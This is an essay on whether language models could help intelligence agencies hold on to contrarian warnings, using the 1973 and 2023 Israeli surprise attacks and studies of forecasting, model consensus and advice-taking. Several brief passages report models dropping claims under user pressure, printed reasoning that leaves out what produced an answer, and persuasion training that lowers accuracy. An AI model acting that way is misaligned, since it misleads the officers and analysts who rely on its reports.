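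Most of the improvement seems to have come from lower forecasts overall. The average forecast fell from 49% to 39%, still far above 15%. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the model's chance of ranking the first higher rose only from 72% to 74%. When most events don't happen, lowering every forecast can improve the average score, but it also lowers the forecasts for the rare events that do happen. An agency worried about surprise attacks would want to check whether a base-rate prompt had helped the model distinguish crises that lead to attacks from those that don't, or had only lowered its forecasts. Lu and Zhang changed the prompt and the article selection together, so the effect of each can't be separated.

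The obvious next step is to give the model the base rate. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting system on much stronger models and gave it the historical frequency for questions drawn from data series. This had a negligible effect, because the system could find better data by searching. But share prices and temperatures have long public records, and no comparable record exists for armies massing on a border. An agency would have to compile its own list of cases and argue about what belongs on it.

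### How similar the answers of different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggested that an analyst who wants a minority hypothesis can't count on finding one by asking several models. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to fall into two groups, which described time as a river or as a weaver. The paper concluded that developers would have to fix this similarity in training.

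*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) repeated the example with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and a long tail instead of two groups. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. Dozens of other comparisons made up the rest, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, and the weaver was only the fourth most common.

Most of that tail came from responses with several metaphors. Among the 617 responses with only one, the river's share rose to 85%. This means the models could produce unusual ideas but rarely gave them first.

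*Artificial Hivemind* had also counted two responses as nearly the same if their computed similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both responses answered the same prompt. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear how varied the models' responses should be.

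The claim about training did not hold up, because Schaeffer and colleagues reliably raised the measured variety by changing only the prompt. This helps an agency that can't retrain a commercial model, but it does not show that prompting can raise variety to a human level.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided similarity scores by asking for single words. Each of 105 models received 96 requests, eight times each. The models answered "Name a tree" with "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for any word at all, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of 20 categories for which psychologists had collected human answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

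Word frequency does not explain this. Of the words offered in each category, the favourite was the most common in text only 14 times out of 96. If models had answered in proportion to how often each word appears in text, as the perfectly trained model in the 90/10 example does, the favourite would have taken about 12% of answers on average instead of 63%. Parikh also followed three open model families through post-training. Most of the movement towards the shared answer came when developers trained the model on examples of good replies, and later stages changed little. Raters' preferences for familiar text may therefore matter less than the argument about post-training implies, at least for one-word answers.

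When models avoided the favourite answer, they mostly chose the same alternative. Among answers to the request for a condiment other than "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". This result is less obvious, but it matters more for an analyst. An analyst who asks a model for an alternative to "exercise" may likewise get the standard one, perhaps "a show of force", and stop there, feeling that they have considered both sides. The hypothesis that mattered in 1973 might have come third or fourth.

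These studies show that different models' first answers tend to coincide on tasks such as naming a tree, where any tree is correct and no evidence favours one over another. Assessing an army depends on evidence, so the studies don't show that the models would interpret the same troop movements in the same way.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a list. Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of the sharpening to raters' preference for familiar text, call their version verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers, with a probability for each, in a single response. A model asked for one explanation typically gives the most familiar one, so asking for five forces it to include less familiar ones. The method also helps because models can often describe a range of answers that they fail to produce when asked repeatedly for one.

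Asking for many answers may produce the variety even without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers to compare the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. An analyst who only wants a long list could therefore skip the probabilities. They are still worth asking for because a list without them doesn't show whether an invasion is more likely than a parade.

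More variety can also mean more bad answers, which is why *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns against judging variety apart from quality. If a model lists "limited war" among its explanations for every Egyptian exercise, only a change in the probability it gives that explanation could serve as a warning.

People who depart from the consensus usually forecast less accurately, which is a further reason for caution. In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) analysed 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people in a tournament funded by the American government. The best predictor of outcomes was a consensus weighted towards people who had been accurate and who updated often. Martin then pushed each consensus forecast away from 50% by raising the probabilities to the power 1.5, the same operation used to illustrate how post-training shrinks a minority view.

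Martin's measure of accuracy depends only on how forecasts rank, and pushing them all in this way does not change the ranking. The result therefore does not show that shrinking the minority view helped, but it does show that a well-built consensus is hard to beat. Martin adds that a dissenter with a good record deserves more weight because they may know something others do not. Agencies have no such record for a hypothesis that a model produced on request.

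### Groups of models and summaries of opinions

An agency might hope to preserve minority views by having several copies of a model debate. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared such debates with human discussions. The human groups had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one copy of a DeepSeek model for each participant and started it with the answer that person had given before the discussion.

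Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The model groups agreed 85% of the time in ordinary chat mode and 96% in a mode that reasons before answering. Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the model could not rely on the famous solution. In this version, 99% of the reasoning groups agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

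Hiding the other members' messages cut agreement from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The reasoning copies mostly reached the same answer alone, even though they had started from different ones, much like the eleven analysts who all rely on a single assessment. Most of this evidence comes from one model and a puzzle, although a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did. An agency that wants independent opinions probably needs different models and different selections of reports rather than more copies of the same model.

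Summarizing is a more common use of models, and their summaries also represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. A separate program, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Scores were lower for people who believed most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

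Many of those people felt unusual but held fairly ordinary views. A second analysis therefore selected opinions whose text was unusual, and these scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002. The effect is consistent but small, and the scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters.

Even a proportionate summary would not be good enough for an intelligence agency. If 39 reports describe troop movements and one describes Soviet families boarding aircraft, the report about the families is the most informative, but it would get only a fortieth of the space. The summarizer would have to give more space to reports that better distinguish between the possible explanations, and these models had no instruction to do that.

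### Tests of competing-hypotheses methods

Intelligence agencies already have a method for this, called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so however alarming or reassuring it sounds, it doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

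Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with models in *Before the Action*. They removed the conclusions from 988 scientific papers, company filings, accounts of computer failures and accident reports. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses from the remaining facts, once directly and once with 12 techniques, including Heuer's, adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts. Another model compared the results in pairs, and its rankings agreed closely with those of human experts.

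The effect depended heavily on the model. With the techniques, Kimi K2.5 won 21% of its comparisons, up from 12%, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 57%, down from 72%. Stronger models did not gain systematically more or less than weaker ones.

The detailed ratings are more encouraging for intelligence work than this summary suggests. Claude Opus 4.6's rating fell by 75 to 129 points on the scientific papers, where the task was to propose a single idea, but by only 9 to 18 points on finance, computer failures and accidents, where the model could offer several explanations. On accident investigations, which most resemble an analyst's problem, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques. However, none of the cases involved an adversary who might be hiding or disguising something.

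Zhong and colleagues also read the models' working notes and found that, in several cases, a model listed a good range of hypotheses while applying the techniques and then left most of them out of its final answer. An agency that kept only the final answer would not know that the model had considered them. An agency can easily avoid this by asking for the whole table along with the conclusion.

The ratings in this test measured whether hypotheses fitted the facts supplied, differed from one another and suggested something to check, not whether they were true. The judging model rated the hypotheses of three leading models above those taken from the experts' reports, even though some of the experts had spent months finding out what had happened. The qualities it rated are useful in a list of possibilities, but the list also needs probabilities.

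In Murphy's forecasting system, the model updated a short record after every search, listing its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy tested the system with and without this record on 400 questions, using an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The record added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but none for GPT-5.4.

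The gains came almost entirely from questions where the model could see a market price. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the record and 84.2 with it, while copying the price would have scored 81.5. Keeping a record may therefore have done more to stop the model from discarding a good consensus estimate than to help it improve on one. In a separate comparison, the complete system's lead over the price was too small to distinguish from chance.

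### A procedure for an analyst

These results suggest a procedure that an analyst could use with any current model, though no experiment has tested the whole of it.

1. Before the model has seen the official estimate, ask for base rates from at least two reference classes, with every case named.
2. Ask for at least five explanations of the reports, with probabilities that add up to 100%. The third and fourth explanations may be the useful ones.
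3. For each important report, ask how probable it would be under each explanation.
4. Multiply the numbers in a spreadsheet, and compare the result with the model's direct answer.
5. Ask which report, if it arrived tomorrow, would change the estimate most, and then look for it.

The table below applies this to 5 October 1973. The probabilities are invented, and the table includes only four explanations for brevity. The third and fourth columns cover one piece of evidence each and give its probability under each explanation. The calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent once the explanation is known.

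| Explanation | Starting probability | Egypt lacks long-range bombers | Soviet families leave | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 70% | 0.9 | 0.02 | 19% |
| Show of force to win concessions | 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Limited war | 8% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 53% |
| War to retake all of Sinai | 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1% |

The chance of war rises from 10% to about 55%. The lack of bombers, which Aman relied on heavily, is strong evidence against a war for the whole of Sinai but doesn't help distinguish an exercise from a limited war. Without the row for limited war, the same evidence gives only a 3% chance of war. An analyst could judge every report sensibly and still miss the attack because one explanation was missing from the list.

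The fifth step guards against a conception that nothing could refute. In this example, a report that Egypt had sent its reservists home would count strongly against both kinds of war, and a report that it had cleared its minefields at the canal would count for them. If prompting the model produces no example of a report that would change its estimate, the estimate may rest on such a conception.

The numbers in the third step are the weakest part, because they come from the same model that may share the conception. If the model rates an exercise as an equally good explanation for the departure of the Soviet families, it will enter 0.5 in the top row, and the calculation will reproduce that judgment. Calculating with the model's own numbers has not improved forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues found that prompting for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse, and when Murphy had a model estimate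 likelihoods and combined them by formula, the forecasts were somewhat less accurate than the model's ordinary ones. The calculated figure is therefore more useful as a check than as the forecast. If it is 55% and the model's direct answer is 5%, someone should find out which row or column accounts for the gap.

That comparison also tests whether a hypothesis the model produces on request affects its own estimate. The models in the study of the 2026 Iran war gave high probabilities both to an attack and to diplomacy coming first, depending on the question, so a model could easily give war a 10% probability in a list and 1% in its next answer. None of these experiments measured this kind of inconsistency for a minority hypothesis.

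A researcher could do so by asking one copy of the model the direct question before any list exists, and asking another copy after it has written the list. Both copies would then receive a report such as the one about the Soviet families. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares models' judgements with Bayes' rule on a much simpler question, whether a man or a woman who performed surgery is more likely to be a doctor. If both copies in the intelligence test changed their answers by the same amount, writing the list would have changed what the analyst read but not how the model handled the evidence.

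## Evidence on whether people believe contrarian warnings

Given the right questions, a model might have listed a limited war as a possibility on 5 October 1973, but this would have helped only if somebody with the authority to call up reservists had acted on it. Some people inside Israeli intelligence gave roughly correct warnings before the attacks of 1973 and 2023. What happened to those warnings is a fair guide to how an organization might receive the same warning from a model.

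### How officers stopped the warnings of 1973

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov kept track of Egyptian units for Israel's Southern Command, which defended the Suez Canal. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, on 1 and 3 October 1973 he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents pointing to Egyptian preparations for war. He argued that the exercise might be cover for an attack. Gedalia did not forward the documents to Aman's headquarters, and Zeira heard of them only after the war.

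Just before the 1973 war, another officer warned that Syria would attack, and his superiors reprimanded him for it, according to the Agranat Commission's declassified records (Keinon, *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*).

Yoel Ben Porat, the head of Aman's signals unit, took his doubts to Zeira. He wanted to call up some reservists, partly to find out whether the Egyptians were really holding an exercise. According to Ben Porat's testimony, reported by Cohen (2014), Zeira answered that intelligence should protect the country's nerves and not shock society and the economy, and added, "I do not permit you to draft even a quarter of a reservist." The Agranat Commission later criticized Zeira for not using other available measures that might have revealed more about the enemy's plans.

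Doubt was also much more common than Aman's estimates implied. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in the research department thought war was certain or highly likely. The ministers and generals who relied on the department did not know this, because its appraisal gave only one answer, "low probability".

A model that sent its assessment to several readers at once would have made it harder for one colonel to hold a warning back. But it would not have persuaded Zeira, who knew exactly what Ben Porat thought and still refused.

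### Sergeant V and the warnings of 2023

The signals analyst who matched a Hamas exercise to the Jericho Wall plan in July 2023 appears to be the non-commissioned officer known publicly as Sergeant "V". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, quotes an email she sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack. She wrote that Hamas already had forces that had practised the plan and that "it is no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

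A senior officer in her unit also wrote, reasonably, that analysts needed to separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic. Analysts could have used the captured plan to do this by listing the preparations it required and watching for them, but according to Hanauer and Connell, nobody ordered them to.

Superiors also dismissed warnings from soldiers who watched the border through cameras. When the soldiers reported men in civilian clothes examining the ground by the fence with maps, a superior told them the men were farmers. A commander threatened one soldier with a court martial if she went on talking "nonsense". Most of these soldiers were young women, and Hanauer and Connell think their sex and low rank both counted against them.

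It is less certain how far up the warnings went. Harding writes in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (2024) that a female non-commissioned officer sent her superiors three written warnings over six months. Army sources gave Israeli broadcasters a different account of the report that predicted as many as 250 captives, saying that the signals unit had drawn no clear conclusions from it and had not sent it to the highest-ranking officers. A junior officer in the Gaza Division came across it on 1 October and saw what it meant, but discussed it only with other junior people. The army sources had an interest in protecting their superiors, though the junior officers also had an interest in their own version.

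The warnings were also hard to compare. Some of the soldiers and analysts reported only what they had seen, some added that things seemed to be changing, and a few predicted an invasion. American agencies tie phrases to numbers, so that "very likely" means a probability of roughly 80%. Without a similar scale, a commander who received ten such messages could not tell whether the writers thought the danger was 2% or 60%.

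### The devil's advocate unit

In 1974, after the Agranat Commission's inquiry, Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, set up a department to argue against its own assessments. The department's nickname, *ipcha mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true. According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), experienced officers whom the other analysts respected wrote papers countering the research division's conclusions, as well as papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expected. Their memos went directly to the head of Aman and all the major decision-makers, so no intermediate officer could stop them.

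Any other analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticizing his own department. Kuperwasser writes that senior officers did not hold these memos against the analysts who wrote them, but that analysts seldom wrote any. He suggests that the official assessment might already have included their views. However, he ran the research division until 2006, so he was describing his own management. It is just as possible that his analysts did not believe him when he said they could write such memos without consequences.

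By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Its head challenged the conception of Hamas four times in September, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual strategy session on the 26th, and argued his case to the head of Aman on the 27th. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving closer together and the rival Palestinian Authority showed signs of recovery.

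This account comes from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack. But he says both notes circulated widely, so many people could contradict him if he had made them up. The warning was about Hamas's motives and gave no date, and "confrontation" could have meant another round of rockets. All four warnings came within a week from one man making one argument, so a reader had reason to count them as one piece of evidence.

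Accounts differ on why the unit lost influence. *How Israel misread Hamas*, an essay in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, argues that an office whose job is to contradict a good intelligence service must be wrong most of the time, and that senior officers eventually stopped listening. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* puts more weight on personal relations. It reviews a book by three Israeli intelligence specialists who had access to Aman's internal documents and concluded that the unit was effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief. Constant criticism strained the unit's relations with the researchers, who could reply that the critics did not know the material well enough. The book also proposes judging the unit by whether it made the researchers examine their assumptions, rather than by how often it was right.

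American intelligence considered a similar office after the 1973 war but did not set one up at the time. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, describes a November 1974 study in which the staff of CIA director William Colby interviewed senior intelligence managers. Most disliked the idea. Some said that a person assigned to disagree drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows it is a role. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with the result other than worry about it. Managers were most willing to accept the versions that were least likely to change anything. According to Marchio, lessons from the failed attempt still helped to bring about later ways of challenging assessments, such as the CIA director's Red Cell, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

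### When a warning that is probably wrong still justifies action

The manager's question about what to do with such a warning has an answer, called the cost-loss rule. Suppose that a precaution costs C and that without it an attack would cause an extra loss of L. Taking the precaution costs C whether or not the attack comes. Doing without it costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

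p > C / L

If C is 5% of L, a warning with only a 10% chance of being right still justifies action. Over a hundred such warnings, taking the precaution every time costs 100C, while ignoring them all means suffering about ten attacks unprepared, which costs 10L, or 200C. Some of Colby's managers came close to this reasoning when they accepted that a devil's advocate might be useful where the minority view, if right, would have very serious consequences for the United States.

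L should include only the loss that a precaution would prevent. A general mobilization ordered an hour before an attack prevents little, but there are much cheaper measures. Hanauer and Connell quote the commander of one of the first battalions to respond on 7 October 2023 as saying that with one hour's notice he would have closed the approach roads and had his fighters outside and equipped. Waking a battalion costs almost nothing compared with calling up reservists. If its cost were 0.1% of the loss it prevented, then at a 1% chance of attack the expected benefit would be ten times the cost. The Israeli commanders who discussed the activated SIM cards that night could have justified this step without believing that an invasion was coming.

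A precaution can do harm beyond the money spent on it. Syria was said to fear an Israeli attack in the autumn of 1973, and an Israeli call-up could have looked like preparation for one. If mobilizing makes war more likely, C is larger than the price of the reservists' time, and the threshold is higher.

### How false alarms weaken the next warning

The Israeli alert of spring 1973 is usually said to have cost more than 10 million dollars. Assume that being ready would have prevented 200 million dollars of damage in a war, which is an invented figure and probably a low one. The ratio of cost to damage prevented would then be about 0.05, and a 10% chance of attack would have justified the expense. The alert may have been a good decision even though no attack came.

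The outcome nevertheless seemed to prove that Egyptian build-ups were harmless. Zeira told the commission that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. He said that an officer who sees the same thing for the fourth time takes it as "data of a drill", according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

Some discounting of this sort is rational, and the amount can be calculated. Suppose that 10% of a discerning source's warnings come true, compared with 1% of a routine contrarian's, and that a commander does not know which kind of source is giving the warnings. A false alarm is slightly more likely from the contrarian (0.99 against 0.90), so each one lowers the odds that the source is discerning by about 9%. A correct warning is ten times as likely from the discerning source, so each one multiplies those odds by ten. The table gives the chance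 that the next warning is right.

| Record so far | Commander starts undecided (50%) | Commander starts trusting (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings yet | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 false alarms | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 10 false alarms | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 false alarms and 1 correct warning | 8.1% | 9.5% |

With a threshold of 5%, three false alarms are just enough to stop the undecided commander from acting, because they lower the chance of attack from 5.5% to 4.9%. That small drop is no reason to dismiss the fourth warning as another drill, and the remaining risk still justifies any precaution with a threshold below 4.9%. One success makes up for about 24 failures. Al Majalla is therefore right that a devil's advocate will usually be wrong, but this alone did not make the unit useless. Its readers needed to know whether it was right one time in ten or one time in a hundred.

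*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which people decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads against ice. A decision aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly made no detectable difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Salting roads is a repeated decision with quick feedback, unlike mobilizing an army, but the result suggests that an agency would gain more by stating probabilities than by suppressing a few doubtful warnings.

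### Assigned and authentic dissent

Psychologists have tested the complaint of Colby's managers that an appointed devil's advocate is artificial. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a person who really disagreed with groups in which someone had been told to play one of three versions of the role. The genuine dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the role-players. In a related experiment on a personal-injury case, Nemeth and colleagues found that a role-player tended to make people think of more support for what they already believed.

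An appointed critic can still be better than none. In a meta-analysis of experiments, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. Most such experiments use students or other volunteers who meet once, so they provide little evidence about an office that has criticized the same colleagues for fifty years.

A language model told to argue against the official estimate is also playing a role, and its readers know it. It might be more persuasive if an analyst asked for its estimate before showing it the official one and the two differed, because nobody would have assigned the disagreement. But human dissenters may impress people partly because they are risking something, and a model has nothing at stake. Researchers could test whether unassigned disagreement is more persuasive by giving two groups the same text, telling one that the model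 had been ordered to disagree and the other that it had reached its conclusion on its own.

Two experiments have put language models in the role of critic. In one, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*) gave groups a recommendation from a separate AI system and added a language model that objected either to the recommendation or to the majority's opinion. Some evidence suggested that objecting to the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI system more appropriately. The critic did not add much to people's workload, and groups preferred one that could reply to them.

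Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied a situation closer to Sergeant V's. They formed 12 groups, each with three people in senior roles and one in a junior role, and had a model supply counterarguments in some of the discussions. Participants, especially the juniors, were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when the model took part. The study had only 48 participants and used satisfaction as a main measure, so it cannot show that the groups made better decisions. It does suggest a modest use for such a model: raising an awkward possibility first so that a junior officer can agree with it.

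### How much weight people give a machine that disagrees

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice by how far people move towards it:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only its supposed source. They measured how much weight people gave the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. In one experiment, the average weight was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. National security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

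Under the cost-loss rule, even a small weight on the model's warning could be enough to justify acting. Suppose that a commander puts the chance of war at 2% and a model puts it at 40%. With a weight of 0.3 on the model's estimate, the commander moves to about 13%. Any weight above 0.08 would raise the estimate above a threshold of 5%. But average weights can be misleading, because people often keep their first estimate instead of combining it with someone else's (Soll and Larrick, 2009). A commander who does that stays at 2% however good the advice is.

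People also seem to forgive a machine's mistakes less easily than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants who had seen a statistical model make errors were less willing to bet on its forecasts, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. People may therefore be reluctant to trust a system whose warnings will be wrong nine times in ten even when it works properly.

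These experiments used simple algorithms, and people may respond differently to a system that can argue its case. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One version of the assistant followed the advice of superforecasters, and another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. People with either assistant were between 24% and 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no numerical forecasts. So people do use a model's forecasts and benefit from them. Less reassuringly, the flawed assistant helped about as much as the good one in the main analysis. When one unusual question was left out, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one.

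The best evidence that a model can shift an entrenched belief comes from studies of conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with a model that answered their particular arguments. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a later experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. This made no significant difference to the effect, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than who seemed to be making them.

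It is harder to argue someone out of a strategic conception than a conspiracy theory. The model in these studies could cite settled facts about the past, but on 5 October 1973 there were none about what Sadat would do the next day. An Israeli officer's superiors also shared the conception and had built a defence plan on it.

### The danger of believing a model too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it, or to miss what it does not report. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for it in a national-security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

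People's reliance on the AI system depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An agency that gives its officers a half-day course on language models could therefore move them from distrust to too much trust. However, the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and officers with years of training may not show the same pattern.

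Persuasiveness is not a sign of accuracy either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became more persuasive when they were post-trained for persuasion or prompted to pack their answers with facts, but these methods also tended to make their claims less accurate. An analyst would have trouble judging whether a long, detailed and confident case for war was sound.

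If officers trusted a model too much, that would more often reinforce the agency's conception than help a contrarian warning. A model that has learned the conception will repeat it every day in its ordinary summaries, and an officer who relies on them will have less reason to read the raw reports. A contrarian answer has to overcome what the officer already thinks, so an officer who trusts the model too much on a quiet day could still trust it too little in a crisis.

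Experiments on joint decisions suggest that people are not good at knowing when to overrule a model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better of the two, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse.

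### What changes when the dissenter is a machine

Commanders can't punish a language model for dissent or block its promotion, and it has no working relationship with the researchers it contradicts. Its warnings can go to a general as easily as to a lieutenant. Late in the night before the Hamas attack, the Israeli chief of staff asked Aman to review its information on the assumption that Hamas might want war after all. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior officer about Gaza. If someone had asked, a model with access to the files could have produced such a review in minutes during any week of that summer.

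When Sergeant V wrote a third warning after two had failed, her readers could infer from her persistence something about how sure she was. They could not infer this from a model's repeated warnings, because a model can easily write as many as anyone requests. If an agency attached a machine-written dissent to every estimate, the dissents would soon become routine and its officers would learn to skip them.

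A user can also get a reassuring answer by rerunning the model or changing the prompt. If a model predicts war in nine runs out of ten, a commander who dislikes that answer can run it again, with a 65% chance of getting at least one reassuring answer in ten tries. He can also tell the model that the best-informed people in the country disagree. That kind of pressure made prompted models drop their claims in the experiments on implanted beliefs. Siman-Tov could say afterwards what he had written, but a model's discarded warnings leave no record unless the agency logs every run and somebody other than the commander can read the log.

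Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, note that human assessments are easy to explain and have a clear chain of accountability. They recommend treating a model's outputs as data points for an analyst, not as finished intelligence. This is sensible for ordinary reporting, but it means a contrarian warning must again pass through an analyst whose career is at risk. An officer can check each step of a model's printed reasoning against the reports, but that reasoning may leave out what actually produced the answer, as it did when models failed to mention their knowledge of later events.

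### A scored record, named indicators and a written answer

An agency would do better to give its officers good reasons to believe a model than to make the model more convincing. The most direct reason would be a record of the model's past dissents. The agency would record each disagreement with the official estimate, along with a probability and a date by which the question would be settled, and later count how many proved right. Even thirty dissents would be informative, because a discerning source that is right 10% of the time has an 82% chance of being right at least twice in thirty tries, while a contrarian that is right 1% of the time has about a 4% chance.

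The devil's advocate unit would have needed years to build such a record. A model could build one in months by covering many countries at once, as long as the events came after its training. Forecasting tournaments have shown that scoring works for ordinary questions. Nobody has published a record limited to a model's dissents from an intelligence agency, or tested whether officers would trust the model more after seeing one. The experiments on algorithm aversion give reason to doubt that they would, since many participants still preferred the human after seeing that the algorithm had the better record.

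A warning would be easier to check if it listed indicators that should appear within, say, two weeks if it is right, along with how probable each would be if the other side were only training. Readers would agree to the list before the reports arrive. An officer could still call the next exercise a drill, but he would first have to explain why he had accepted a different reading of it two weeks earlier. Hanauer and Connell recommend a version of this called "What If?", in which analysts assume that a surprise has happened and work backwards to its warning signs. They also cite a RAND study in which intelligence reports that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. That finding concerns the contents of reports, and no one has tested whether agreeing on indicators beforehand makes anyone believe a contrarian warning.

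In September 2023, the unit's notes went to every decision-maker and apparently changed nothing. A duty to answer such notes in writing addresses this problem. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends something like the State Department's dissent channel, through which staff can send contrary views to senior officials without fear of retaliation. The department's rules call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. That would be much too slow for a warning of war, which might need a reply within a day.

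The evidence on such a duty is indirect. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements. This requirement encouraged people to think self-critically mainly when they knew about it before making up their minds and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. People who had already committed themselves tended to look for arguments to defend their position. An officer should therefore learn of the duty before reading the warning and send the answer to someone whose opinion he cannot guess. Otherwise, the duty may only lead officers to write better justifications for dismissing warnings.

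An officer who answers a warning should give his own probability and say which of its premises he rejects. The organization could then score the people who dismiss warnings as well as those who give them. The lieutenant colonel who thought Sergeant V's scenario was imaginary may have been right about every earlier Hamas exercise, but without a record nobody can tell how reliable his judgement was.
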